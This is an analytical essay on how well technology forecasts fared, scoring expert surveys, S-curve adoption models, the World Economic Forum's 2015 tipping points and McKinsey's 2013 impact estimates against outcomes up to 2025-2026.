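It was hard to tell from the forecasts of breakthroughs whether expert judgement beats a trend line, because the two methods had answered different questions. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tests both methods on the same questions. It compares the cost ranges that experts had given for six energy technologies in earlier surveys with the ranges that four simple models, some using Wright's law and others Moore's law, would have produced from the data available at the time. It then checks both sets of ranges against actual costs in 2019, at most ten years later.

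The models forecast costs more accurately than the experts. Their 90% ranges contained the actual outcome much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their middle estimates were closer for five of the six technologies. Yet both methods overestimated costs for five of the six. The researchers suspect that policy and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, so that even recent history was of little use for predicting costs.

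The six energy technologies all benefited from the same decade of climate policy, so they are closer to one or two independent cases than to six. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the researchers warn against concluding that models generally beat experts. In Farmer and Lafond's broader sample, by contrast, progress was slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. The energy results therefore don't justify lowering every cost forecast.

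Experts also underestimated how fast battery prices would fall. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, whose best-fit line puts battery packs at about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a price the market reached around 2024. The paper instead recommends a learning curve in which the price falls 28% with each doubling of cumulative production, which gives $27 in 2050. That is only four doublings below $100, or about six years at the recent 60% yearly growth in production, so the 2050 price depends heavily on when growth slows.

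New technologies have little history to extrapolate, and the forecaster has to decide which production to count. Suppose manufacturers have made 100 machines of some type, including one of a new variant, and then make 31 more of the variant. Suppose also that cost falls 20% each time cumulative production doubles. If manufacturers learn only from making the variant, production has doubled five times, from 1 to 32, and the variant's cost falls to 33% of its starting level. If they learn from making all machines of that type, production has risen only 31%, from 100 to 131, and the cost falls to 92%. *The structure of technological learning* finds that such choices can materially change projections for equipment that makes hydrogen from water, even with the same learning rate.

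Experts may be more useful for projecting costs if they answer easier questions, such as how complex a technology's design is and how much it needs customising for each site. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which researchers use these ratings to find similar technologies, then look up how quickly those got cheaper. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs.

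### Trends that broke and trends that were misread

Between 1990 and 2004, the top clock speed of Intel's PC processors rose from 33 megahertz to 3.8 gigahertz, doubling about every two years. Twenty more years at that rate would have brought it to around 3,400 gigahertz, but the fastest PC processors in 2024 ran at about 6 gigahertz.

The trend had depended on engineers being able to lower the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, so that a chip with more and faster transistors used no more power than before. By about 2005 they could not lower the voltage much further, because current leaked through transistors that were supposed to be off, and faster chips would have overheated. Transistor counts kept rising, as Moore had projected, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. But the rise in clock speeds, which buyers had noticed most, ended.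 Chip engineers saw this coming, but no one could have predicted it from the curve alone.

Costs can also begin to fall faster than a past trend implied. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of launching cargo into orbit closely follows Wright's law, but that the learning curve became steeper around 2010. A forecast that extended the older curve would have been too pessimistic. The paper projects that the cost will fall from about $3,800 per kilogram today to $300 in 2040, assuming that the amount of cargo launched keeps growing at the faster pace seen since about 2010.

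Ray Kurzweil's forecast of life expectancy started from an overstated trend. Kurzweil, who expected exponential progress in almost everything, wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would rise by more than a year annually within a decade. The actual gain was about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up by preventing early deaths, which they can do only once. Extending the correct US rate would also have produced too high a forecast. American life expectancy was about 77 in 2001, and adding 0.2 years annually gives nearly 82 for 2024, when it was 79.

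## Predicting how fast people and firms adopt

Even a correct price forecast does not show how many people will buy a product, or how soon. The number of users usually follows an S-curve, and the most common version is the logistic curve:

new users per year = k × y × (1 − y/L)

Here y is the share of people using the technology, L is its eventual ceiling, and k is the early growth rate. While y is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the number of users grows almost exponentially. Growth is fastest when y reaches half of L, then slows as fewer potential users remain.

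In the table below, three technologies each start with 1% of households and a ceiling of 100%. They differ only in k.

| Early growth rate k | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3% | 4.3% | 17% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1.5% | 6.9% | 36% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 11% | 60% | Nearly 100% |

After a year, the three shares are too close to distinguish with an ordinary consumer survey, but after ten years the highest is more than three times the lowest. The gap has mostly closed by year 20, so predicting that nearly everyone will eventually own a device is much safer than predicting how many will own one in ten years.

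The ceiling is even harder to estimate from early data. With k at 0.4, lowering the ceiling from 100% to 20% reduces the share after three years only from 3.2% to 3.0%, but reduces the share after ten years from 36% to 15%. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain that early data reveal a lot about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling or the turning point. They also construct S-curves that grow exponentially until they reach half their ceiling, so even perfect data from before that point cannot reveal the ceiling.

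Theodore Modis, who estimates that he has fitted at least 15,000 S-curves, writes in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) that if the data cover half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling can still be off by 20% in either direction, at 95% confidence. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, reports that some researchers don't trust any estimate of the ceiling made before the curve's midpoint. Fitted curves also tend to level off too early and too low. Modis tried to correct for this, but a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later.

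Forecasts of new consumer technologies often err in the opposite direction. In 2015, driverless cars and connected clothes had almost no users, so forecasters had too little adoption data to fit a curve and had to guess the growth rate.

### The World Economic Forum's 21 tipping points

The World Economic Forum's March 2015 survey is a good test because it defined each of its 21 tipping points by a number or a "first". Respondents chose a period from "it has already happened" to "20+ years", or answered "never". The forum published the share who answered ten years or less. The survey report names executives and experts among the respondents, and the forum's *5 ways tech shifts are impacting humanity* (2015) also mentions young people and academics.

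The table below marks each tipping point twice, once strictly and once leniently. Under strict marking, the event must have happened as worded, after the survey and by the end of 2025, and "people" means people worldwide. Under lenient marking, an event also counts if it happened only in rich countries, only partially or on a small scale, or before the survey, and watches count as clothes.

ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 74% of people were online in 2025. The closest measure of smartphone use is the number of people using mobile internet on their own device. GSMA (2025), the mobile industry's trade body, counted 4.7 billion in 2024, and the figure for 2025 was 4.8 billion, according to iefimerida.gr's *Στα 4,8 δισ. οι χρήστες του ίντερνετ στο κινητό παγκοσμίως* (2026). The AI board member is SKAI, a system built for Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth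 fund. It first took part in a board meeting, with voting rights, on 17 October 2025, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). The evidence for the other outcomes comes from company announcements, public records and market estimates.

| Tipping point | Expected by 2025 | Outcome | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of people wear connected clothes | 91.2% | Connected clothes are rare; smartwatches are common in rich countries | No | Yes |
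| 90% of people have unlimited free storage | 91.0% | 74% of people are online (ITU), and most free accounts have limits | No | Yes |
| 1 trillion connected sensors | 89.2% | About 21 billion connected devices | No | No |
| First robotic pharmacist in the US | 86.5% | Hospital robots have prepared doses since at least 2011, supervised by pharmacists | No | Yes |
| 10% of reading glasses connected | 85.5% | Millions of smart glasses sold, against billions of ordinary pairs | No | No |
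| 80% of people have a digital presence | 84.4% | 74% of people are online (ITU) | No | Yes |
| First 3D-printed car in production | 84.1% | Small runs of vehicles with many printed parts | No | Yes |
| First government replaces its census with big data | 82.9% | Some countries use official registers instead, Denmark since 1981 | No | Yes |
| First implantable mobile phone on sale | 81.7% | None | No | No |
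| 5% of consumer products 3D-printed | 81.1% | Well under 1% | No | No |
| 90% of people use smartphones | 80.7% | 58% use mobile internet on their own device (GSMA) | No | Yes |
| 90% of people have regular internet access | 78.8% | 74% of people are online (ITU) | No | Yes |
| 10% of cars on US roads are driverless | 78.2% | About 0.001% | No | No |
| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | 76.4% | None | No | No |
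| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 75.4% | AI tools help auditors, who remain responsible | No | Yes |
| First tax collected via a blockchain | 73.1% | Ohio and the Swiss canton of Zug took bitcoin through firms that converted it | No | Yes |
| Over half of home internet traffic is for appliances | 69.9% | Video dominates | No | No |
| More trips by car sharing than in private cars | 67.2% | Private cars remain far ahead | No | No |
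| First city of over 50,000 without traffic lights | 63.7% | Thimphu, the capital of Bhutan, already had none in 2015 | No | Yes |
| 10% of world GDP stored on blockchains | 57.9% | Crypto-assets were worth under 3% of GDP | No | No |
| First AI on a corporate board | 45.2% | A Kazakh state fund gave one a vote (Samruk-Kazyna) | Yes | Yes |

Under strict marking, the majority view was wrong about all 21 events, because the only one that happened was also the only one that fewer than half of the respondents had expected.

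Some of these marks are disputable. The blockchain tax is the closest call, because taxpayers paid in bitcoin but the governments received ordinary money. SKAI arrived late if "ten years" means ten years from March 2015. Euronews (2025) calls it potentially the first AI director in Central Asia, rather than the world. A Hong Kong investment firm had announced an algorithm as a board member in 2014, though apparently only as an observer.

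### The Brier score

The shares add up to 16.2 if treated as probabilities, so the respondents as a group expected about 16 of the 21 events to happen. The table gives the resulting Brier scores separately for "first ever" events and for thresholds such as a market share or a number of sensors.

| Type of event | Number | Average share | Happened (strict) | Brier score (strict) | Happened (lenient) | Brier score (lenient) |
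|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ever | 8 | 74% | 1 | 0.58 | 6 | 0.23 |
| Threshold | 13 | 79% | 0 | 0.64 | 6 | 0.33 |
| All | 21 | 77% | 1 | 0.62 | 12 | 0.29 |

Giving every event a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, better than the survey under either set of rules. Under strict marking, a forecast that none of the events would happen would have scored 0.05. The survey would have scored 0.61 if none had happened, so counting the AI director as having happened made its score slightly worse. Counting the blockchain tax as well would improve the strict score only to 0.59.

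These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities, so they may overstate how confident the respondents were. But even if the respondents had given every event a probability of just 55%, their strict score would have been 0.30. The survey also contains fewer than 21 separate tests, because four of its 21 events depend largely on how many people are online or own a phone.

The World Economic Forum left "never" answers out of its average dates. This made little difference for driverless cars, where only 1% of respondents chose "never", but 30.5% chose it for the AI director, which was given an average date of 2026. The forum considered counting "never" as a fixed number, such as 50, but thought this less sound. Counting it as 50 years would move the AI director's average date to about 2038. A median would have avoided the problem, because "never" answers can be ranked last without being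 given a number. The sceptics turned out to be wrong about the AI director, and leaving them out brought the average closer to the actual date.

### First events and thresholds

Forecasts that something would happen for the first time did better than forecasts that adoption would reach a threshold, which makes sense because a single company or government can bring about a first. Kazakhstan's fund could put an AI on its board with one decision, but hundreds of millions of people would have to buy new glasses before 10% of the world's reading glasses were connected.

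Of the survey's respondents, 84.1% expected a 3D-printed car in production by 2025, and almost as many, 81.1%, expected 3D printers to make 5% of all consumer products by then, which is far harder. The survey report gives the size of the 3D-printing industry as $3.3 billion in 2014, while 5% of consumer products, excluding food, would be worth roughly $1 trillion a year. To reach that by 2025, the industry would have had to grow by about 68% a year for 11 years. Printer shipments grew by 68% in 2014, but the industry's revenue grew by only 34%, and at that pace sales would have reached just $83 billion in 2025. Actual sales were about $15 billion, which means average growth of 15% a year.

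When the survey came out, the futurist Steve Sammartino argued in *Why predicting the future is more about sociology than technology* that its results focused too much on what technology could do and too little on social and economic incentives. That criticism fits the thresholds better than the firsts. For example, it became possible to print a cup at home, but most people had no reason to stop buying cups.

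Some thresholds were missed by more than others, and two of the closest misses were for technologies that already had many users. According to the survey report, 43% of the world's people were online in 2015. Reaching the survey's 90% threshold by 2025 would have required an S-curve with a growth rate k of about 0.25, but the actual rise to 74% fits a k of about 0.13. A straight-line forecast would have been much more accurate than the survey. About 16% of people were online in 2005, so extending the 2005 to 2015 trend by another decade gives 70% in 2025.

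Mobile networks spread much as the forum hoped. Its report noted that over 85% of people already lived within a couple of kilometres of a mobile phone tower, and GSMA puts mobile internet coverage at 96%. But 3.1 billion people with coverage do not use mobile internet. In Africa, the share of people without coverage fell from 41% in 2015 to 9% in 2024, while the share who had coverage but did not use it rose by nearly 20 percentage points, to 64%, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*. The main obstacle is the price of a smartphone.

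A single S-curve also fits the world poorly because countries are at different stages. In 2026, 93% of people in high-income countries are online, against 32% in low-income ones. Sandberg and colleagues note that growth can slow differently when a population mixes groups that respond differently, and early data from the fastest group are a poor guide to the others. A technology executive in 2015 would mostly have known people from the fastest group.

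The report also quotes market researchers, whose forecasts had a mixed record. Forrester expected 3.5 billion smartphone subscribers by 2019, close to the roughly 3.8 billion mobile internet users that GSMA counted that year. Forrester described its 3.5 billion as 59% of the population, which implies a population of only 5.9 billion, so the percentage must leave out a large group. Comparing that 59% with the 56% of all people who owned a smartphone in 2024 would make the forecast look worse than it was. Gartner expected yearly sales of smartwatches and fitness bands to rise from 70 million to 514 million within five years, but actual sales in 2020 were under 200 million.

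### Driverless cars

The expectation that 10% of US cars would be driverless by 2025 was implausible even on optimistic assumptions about the technology. Americans had about 260 million cars and light trucks in 2015 and bought around 16 million new ones a year. If driverless cars had gone on sale at the start of 2020, they would have needed to make up about a quarter of new cars from the first year on to reach 10%.

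Specialists were more cautious, but they still expected far too much.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHS Automotive | 2014 | 230,000 self-driving cars sold worldwide in 2025 | Fewer than 10,000 robotaxis in service worldwide |
| IHS Automotive | 2016 | 600,000 sold worldwide in 2025 | As above |
| John Zimmer, president of Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Almost none in 2021 |
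| Boston Consulting Group | 2017 | Shared self-driving electric cars could cover 25% of US miles by 2030 | Not yet due |
| RethinkX | 2017 | Self-driving electric fleets provide 95% of US passenger miles by 2030 | Not yet due |

Between 2014 and 2016, when enthusiasm for driverless cars was growing, IHS more than doubled its forecast for 2025. The later forecast was less accurate, even though it was made closer to 2025.

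RethinkX, a think tank co-founded by the futurist Tony Seba, forecast that by 2021 a ride in a self-driving electric taxi would cost a quarter to a tenth as much per mile as driving a newly bought car. It expected people to give up their own cars as a result, and the number of passenger vehicles in the US to fall from 247 million in 2020 to 44 million in 2030, about 26 million of them robotaxis. But the price advantage did not arrive on time. In 2025, the price-comparison app Obi found that Waymo's rides in San Francisco cost about 30% to 40% more than Uber's and Lyft's. RethinkX counted its ten-year forecast period from regulatory approval, so it could still argue that the period started later than expected.

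Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its target for the end of 2026 is 8,000 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The present fleet is about 0.0014% of American cars. If Waymo kept multiplying its fleet by five every 14 months, it would reach the 26 million robotaxis RethinkX forecast in early 2033, only about three years late. That growth is very unlikely, since the last fivefold increase alone would require more cars than Americans now buy in a year.

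Counting vehicles understates robotaxi use, because each robotaxi works for much of the day while most private cars are parked. Waymo gave 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. However, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives carry no passenger. Even if each robotaxi replaced ten private cars, Waymo's share would be around 0.014%. The survey's forecast would still be wrong under a looser definition of "driverless". About a million Tesla owners worldwide use software that steers the car while they supervise it, and if all of them lived in the US, their cars would make up less than 0.4% of the country's total.

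### Fifty billion connected devices

In 2010 Hans Vestberg, who ran the network equipment maker Ericsson, predicted 50 billion connected devices by 2020. Cisco, which also sells network equipment, published the same number in 2011 and made it famous. Cisco counted 12.5 billion devices in 2010, including phones and computers, so it was forecasting growth of 15% a year.

The research firm IoT Analytics counted 21.7 billion devices in 2020, which means growth of less than 6% a year. Cisco's forecast was too high by a factor of 2.3. Only 11.7 billion of those devices belonged to the Internet of Things if phones, tablets and computers are excluded. Gartner, using a similar definition, predicted in 2013 that there would be 26 billion devices in 2020, and in 2015 it predicted 20.8 billion. Those forecasts were too high by factors of about 2.2 and 1.8. Slow adoption was also an important reason for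 McKinsey's errors about the Internet of Things.

Later forecasts were more accurate, but people kept repeating the old number. In the spring of 2015, Cisco predicted in its yearly forecast of internet traffic that there would be about 24 billion connected devices in 2019. That September, the World Economic Forum still wrote that more than 50 billion were expected by 2020. Even in 2025, there were only around 30 billion, including phones and computers.

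The forum's own threshold of one trillion sensors was much more ambitious, since even 50 billion devices would have needed an average of 20 sensors each to reach it. In the survey, 89.2% of respondents expected the world to reach that threshold by 2025.

### When adoption beat the forecast

Some forecasts of electric car adoption were too low. In 2015 OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, expected about 46 million electric cars on the world's roads in 2040. It raised that forecast to 266 million within a year. By the end of 2024 there were already about 58 million, including plug-in hybrids. OPEC had a reason to hope for a low number, though that does not prove it biased its forecast.

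Earlier forecasts of electric car sales had been too high. Carlos Ghosn, who ran Renault and Nissan, predicted around 2010 that electric cars would make up 10% of new cars in 2020. The actual share that year was about 4%, and it didn't pass 10% until 2022. By 2024, it was the pessimistic forecasts that looked wrong.

Plug-in cars rose from about 0.8% of new cars in 2015 to about a quarter in 2025, which fits an S-curve with a growth rate (k) of about 0.37. A forecaster who had guessed 0.3 would have predicted 14% for 2025. The ceiling is easier to set here than for most new products, because electric cars replace something people already own. *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023) sets it at the total number of passenger cars, so only the growth rate and the timing have to be estimated from the data. The method still assumes that electric cars will eventually replace all the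 others.

Electric cars were easier to adopt because buyers could keep using the same roads and driving licence, and because batteries became cheap faster than most experts expected. Policy also affected adoption. In 2025, plug-in cars made up about half of new cars in China but only about a tenth in the US, where tariffs kept out the cheapest Chinese models. Even a forecaster who knew future battery prices exactly would have needed to predict each country's trade policy and subsidies.

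## How trillion-dollar impact figures are calculated

To turn an adoption forecast into a dollar figure, analysts multiply it by the size of the activity the technology could affect and by the saving where people use the technology. The McKinsey Global Institute explained this method in its 2013 report on twelve technologies.

### From one application to a total

For each technology, McKinsey's researchers picked a few applications that looked likely to have large effects by 2025. They estimated the scale of each one in that year, such as an industry's total operating cost or the number of patients with a disease. For this step they let populations and economies grow but froze technology at its 2013 level. They then estimated adoption and the gain per use, which could be time saved, a lower cost or better health with a price attached. For each application,

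potential impact = scale × adoption × gain per use

The researchers added up the applications and removed overlaps. Otherwise a phone app that runs on a distant server could count under both the mobile internet and the cloud.

Suppose companies would spend $200 billion on call centres in 2025 if they still used 2013 technology. If half of them adopt new software that cuts their call-centre costs by 20%, the potential impact is $20 billion. A careful forecaster might instead give ranges of $180 billion to $220 billion for spending, 40% to 60% for adoption and 16% to 24% for savings. Multiplying the low values gives $11.5 billion, and multiplying the high values gives $31.7 billion, almost three times as much, even though no input differs from its middle value by more than a fifth.

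Errors in the three inputs tend to be in the same direction, because software that works badly saves less money and fewer companies buy it. If the inputs were independent, all three would rarely fall at the same end of their ranges.

### Twelve ranges

| Technology | Potential impact in 2025, $ trillion a year | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile internet | 3.7–10.8 | 2.9 |
| Automation of knowledge work | 5.2–6.7 | 1.3 |
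| Internet of Things | 2.7–6.2 | 2.3 |
| Cloud computing | 1.7–6.2 | 3.6 |
| Advanced robotics | 1.7–4.5 | 2.6 |
| Driverless and nearly driverless vehicles | 0.2–1.9 | 9.5 |
| Next-generation genomics | 0.7–1.6 | 2.3 |
| Energy storage | 0.1–0.6 | 6.0 |
| 3D printing | 0.2–0.6 | 3.0 |
| Advanced materials | 0.2–0.5 | 2.5 |
| Advanced oil and gas recovery | 0.1–0.5 | 5.0 |
| Wind and solar power | 0.2–0.3 | 1.5 |
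| Total after removing overlaps | 14–33 | 2.4 |

The twelve ranges add up to $16.7 trillion to $40.4 trillion, so removing the overlaps takes off about a sixth.

The width of a range in this table is a poor guide to how much the forecasters knew. The automation of knowledge work has the narrowest range, even though the design behind today's chatbots was still four years away in 2013. Shale drilling and wind turbines were already established industries that year, yet their ranges are wider.

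McKinsey's range for the cloud is wide because most of the estimated value is consumer surplus for people who use internet services that run on it. That surplus ranges from $1.2 trillion to $5.5 trillion a year. McKinsey expected companies to gain another $0.5 trillion to $0.7 trillion a year from cheaper and more productive computing.

### One line worked through

McKinsey's second chapter gives the inputs for estimating the impact of automating knowledge work, meaning work that relies on judgement, analysis or expertise. The inputs cover five groups of occupations.

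| Group | Workers in 2025, million | Their pay, $ trillion | Work software could do, million full-time jobs' worth | Value of each, $ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical, customer service and sales | 125 | 4.4 | 50–65 | 35,000 |
| Education and health care | 55 | 2.8 | 20–30 | 50,000 |
| Science, engineering and IT | 35 | 2.2 | 15 | 60,000 |
| Management | 50 | 2.9 | 15–20 | 60,000 |
| Finance and law | 25 | 1.5 | 10 | 65,000 |
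| Total | 290 | 13.8 | 110–140 | |

The last column is close to average pay in each group, so McKinsey in effect valued a year of automated work at what an employer would have paid a person to do it. For managers, 15 to 20 million full-time jobs' worth of work at $60,000 each comes to $0.9 trillion to $1.2 trillion. Adding up the same calculation for all five groups gives $5.2 trillion to $6.5 trillion, which matches McKinsey's published range apart from rounding.

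The fourth column combines adoption and gain per use. Dividing it by the number of workers shows that McKinsey thought software could do 38% to 48% of all knowledge work by 2025. The column measures working time, so 110 million full-time jobs' worth of work does not mean 110 million people would lose their jobs.

### Putting in the figures for 2025

No standard statistic measures what the world's knowledge workers earn, so this is a rough update of McKinsey's $13.8 trillion figure. In 2013 economists expected world output of about $100 trillion in 2025. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* puts it at $118 trillion, which is 18% higher. Raising McKinsey's figure by the same percentage gives $16.3 trillion, though part of the increase is inflation.

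The best evidence on adoption and gain per use comes from the United States. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports a quarterly survey that asks people who used generative AI at work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed without it. People who did not use it count as zero, so the result combines adoption and gain per use, as McKinsey's figure does. During 2025, generative AI saved American workers an average of 1.8% of their hours.

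Knowledge workers saved more, but nowhere near McKinsey's share.

| Occupations | Work software could do by 2025, according to McKinsey | US hours saved, 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 30–40% | 2.9% |
| Technical professions (US figure: computing and mathematics) | 43% | 3.7% |
| Finance and law (US figure: business and finance) | 40% | 2.3% |

These averages hide changes during the year. In the series by Bick and colleagues, the business and finance figure more than doubled, from 1.5% to 3.3%. They also report that by the second quarter of 2026, managers were saving 3.7% of their hours and computing and mathematical staff were saving 4.8%.

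To see which input matters most, we have to split McKinsey's combined figure into adoption and time saved per user. The interpretation most favorable to its estimate of the gain assumes that every knowledge worker would adopt the software and save 38% to 48% of their time. The data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) shows that 41% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs at the end of 2025. Users save 5.4% of their hours on average, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work*.

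| Input changed | McKinsey | 2025 figure | Result, $ trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5.2–6.7 |
| Scale only | $13.8 trillion | $16.3 trillion | 6.1–7.9 |
| Adoption only | 100% | 41% | 2.1–2.7 |
| Gain per use only | 38–48% | 5.4% | 0.7 |
| All three | | | 0.4 |

Correcting the gain per use changes the result most, dividing it by seven to nine. If McKinsey assumed that not all knowledge workers would adopt the software, it must have expected each user to save even more time, and the error in the gain would be larger. Applying a saving of 3%, near the middle of those for the three occupations above, to the updated pay gives $0.5 trillion instead of $0.4 trillion. Either way, the value captured was between 5% and 10% of the potential.

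The choice of adoption measure matters less than one might expect. TechInformed describes a Federal Reserve staff note that compares three figures for the end of 2025: about 18% of US firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. The calculation gives $0.2 trillion with the 18% figure and $0.7 trillion with the 78% figure. Regular use is also less common than occasional use. In a Gallup survey reported by Fortune (2026), nearly half of employed adults used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only about a quarter used it at least a few times a week.

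A separate official survey supports the low figure for the gain. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that, among people who had used AI at work in the past week, a quarter said it saved them less than an hour and 31% said one to two hours. The typical user therefore saved one to two hours, or 2.5% to 5% of a 40-hour week.

One reason is that people use AI for a small part of their work. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did regularly and which of those they did with generative AI. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) summarises the result as widespread but shallow use. At least a fifth of workers use AI for more than 40% of tasks, but at least half of workers use it for fewer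 than 3% of tasks. Even in the second quarter of 2026, people were using generative AI in only 6.3% of US work hours, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

The time saved per user has also barely changed. Dividing the share of hours saved by the share of workers who use generative AI gives about 5% in every quarter from the start of 2025 to mid-2026, although the models improved a great deal. New users may save less than early ones, which would hide rising gains among the early users. But if the saving per user stayed at 5%, universal adoption would save only 5% of hours. Reaching McKinsey's range would take software that finishes large parts of a job without a person, which is roughly what the 2013 report described.

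These substitutions are imperfect because workers estimate their own savings, and American figures are applied to the whole world, where adoption may be lower. The survey also covers only generative AI, while McKinsey started from the software of 2013, so ten years of improvements in fraud detection, invoice processing and machine translation should count too. Nobody has measured the combined effect of these improvements, but they would have to save about ten times as much time as generative AI does to bring the total up to $5.2 trillion.

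McKinsey's method also values every saved hour at full pay. But in its *Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, the St. Louis Fed points out that workers may take saved time as leisure on the job, which makes them better off without raising output.

### Next to world output

The range of $14 trillion to $33 trillion equals 12% to 28% of world output in 2025. World output has grown by nearly 40% since 2013 after inflation, or by roughly $32 trillion in 2025 prices. If the top of McKinsey's range had appeared in GDP, these twelve technologies would account for all of that growth, leaving nothing for population growth, schooling, or new roads and factories. The bottom of the range would account for about 1.1 percentage points of the world's average annual growth of 2.7%.

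Productivity statistics show no surge of that size. Output per hour in US businesses grew by less than 2% a year between 2013 and 2025, compared with nearly 3% between 1995 and 2005. In advanced economies, output per head grew by about 1.2% a year from 2018 to 2025, based on the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). That is up from 0.7% a year from 2008 to 2017, but the earlier period includes the financial crisis.

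McKinsey compares future output with what it would be if technology were frozen, so its figure could be right even if growth doesn't speed up. Suppose a country's output has grown by 2% a year for a century, entirely because of new technology. After 12 more years at that rate, output is 27% higher than it would have been with frozen technology. McKinsey's method would count the whole 27% as impact, even though growth never rose above its usual rate. Readers can easily mistake a potential impact in the trillions for a claim that growth will speed up.

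Nobody can observe what 2025 would have been like with only 2013 technology. For a single application, researchers can sometimes compare similar firms with and without a new tool, but they can't do this for the mobile internet because nearly everyone who could be in the comparison group also has a phone.

### Benefits that GDP leaves out

GDP mostly measures what people pay. Someone who would pay $10 a month for a map app but gets it free receives $120 a year in consumer surplus, and GDP includes none of it, apart from any advertising. If that person also stops buying satellite navigation devices, GDP may fall even though they are better off.

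Economists have tried to measure this surplus by asking people how much money they would need to give up a service. In experiments published in 2019, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers put this question to tens of thousands of Americans. The median user wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, $8,414 for email, $3,648 for digital maps and $322 for social media. For Facebook, the researchers also carried out some of the offers, paying people only if they stayed off it.

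The amounts for different services cannot simply be added up, because each answer assumes that the person keeps all the other services. Someone who loses email, for example, can still send text messages. Search, email and maps alone would come to nearly $30,000 a person, about half of US output per head at the time.

The wording of the question also changes the answer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein found that the median Facebook user would demand $59 to give it up for a month but would pay only $1 to keep it. In an experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, US students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while their friends stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. TikTok therefore appears to create a large surplus when users are asked about leaving alone, but to make them worse off when they are asked about everyone leaving together.

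Estimates of consumer surplus for whole economies are large but below McKinsey's higher figures. Brynjolfsson, Collis and others surveyed about 40,000 people in 13 countries and estimated the value of ten popular digital services at $2.5 trillion a year, about 6% of those countries' GDP. Collis and Brynjolfsson also estimated that generative AI gave Americans a surplus of $97 billion in 2024, based on 82 million users gaining an average of $98 a month each.

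The $2.5 trillion falls within the range of $1.2 trillion to $5.5 trillion that McKinsey gave for users' surplus from the cloud, but it does not confirm that range. People already had search engines, email and Facebook in 2013, and McKinsey's method counts only what improved afterwards. Measuring only the improvement would have required running the same survey in 2013 and again in 2025. There is therefore no measured outcome to compare with McKinsey's range, and much the same is true of the consumer benefits in the mobile internet estimate.

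### The defence that these are not predictions

McKinsey explains in its notes that its figures do not represent GDP or company revenue, that their order is not a ranking, and that they are not fully adjusted for risk or probability. It also assumes that people overcome the obstacles to a technology.

Leaving out probability matters most when someone adds the figures together. Suppose each of the twelve technologies has a 60% chance of overcoming its obstacles by 2025, independently of the others. The chance that all twelve will is only 0.2%. The expected impact would be 60% of the total, even if McKinsey had got every other input right.

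Only some of those who repeated the estimate included its warnings. One site that reposted the McKinsey Global Institute summary kept the sentence saying the estimate was not predictive. MPICT Center (2013), a technology training programme at California colleges, reposted a press article whose headline gave the $33 trillion figure but not the $14 trillion one. The article described the $33 trillion as potential and mentioned social benefits, but it also compared it with the $100 trillion expected for world output and called the effect "sweeping and disruptive". The blogger Gaskell mistook the list for a ranking and told readers that the mobile internet would be the most disruptive technology, while renewable energy was failing to live up to its hype.

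McKinsey encouraged some of this. The McKinsey Global Institute summary tells business and government leaders that if they wait until the technologies have their full influence, they will be too late to benefit. That advice makes sense only if the potential has a reasonable chance of being realised by about the stated date, which a figure that assumes away all obstacles cannot show. The International Energy Agency's defence of its solar scenarios had the same weakness.

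The defence is valid for the total, because a potential of $33 trillion is compatible with almost any outcome, including one in which the technologies create hardly any value. The total therefore can't fairly be called either a failed forecast or a successful one. Comparing it with GDP can help readers judge whether it was plausible, but not whether it was accurate.

Forecasts of how many knowledge workers there would be in 2025 and what they would earn don't depend on removing obstacles to technology, so they can be checked, at least roughly, against statistics. Estimates of adoption and gain per use do depend on removing those obstacles, so the fair measure is how much of the potential people had captured by the target date. McKinsey later made this kind of check for some of its own estimates. For knowledge work, the share captured is 5% to 10%, and readers may reasonably ask whether anyone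 in 2013 could have expected the remaining obstacles to disappear in 12 years.

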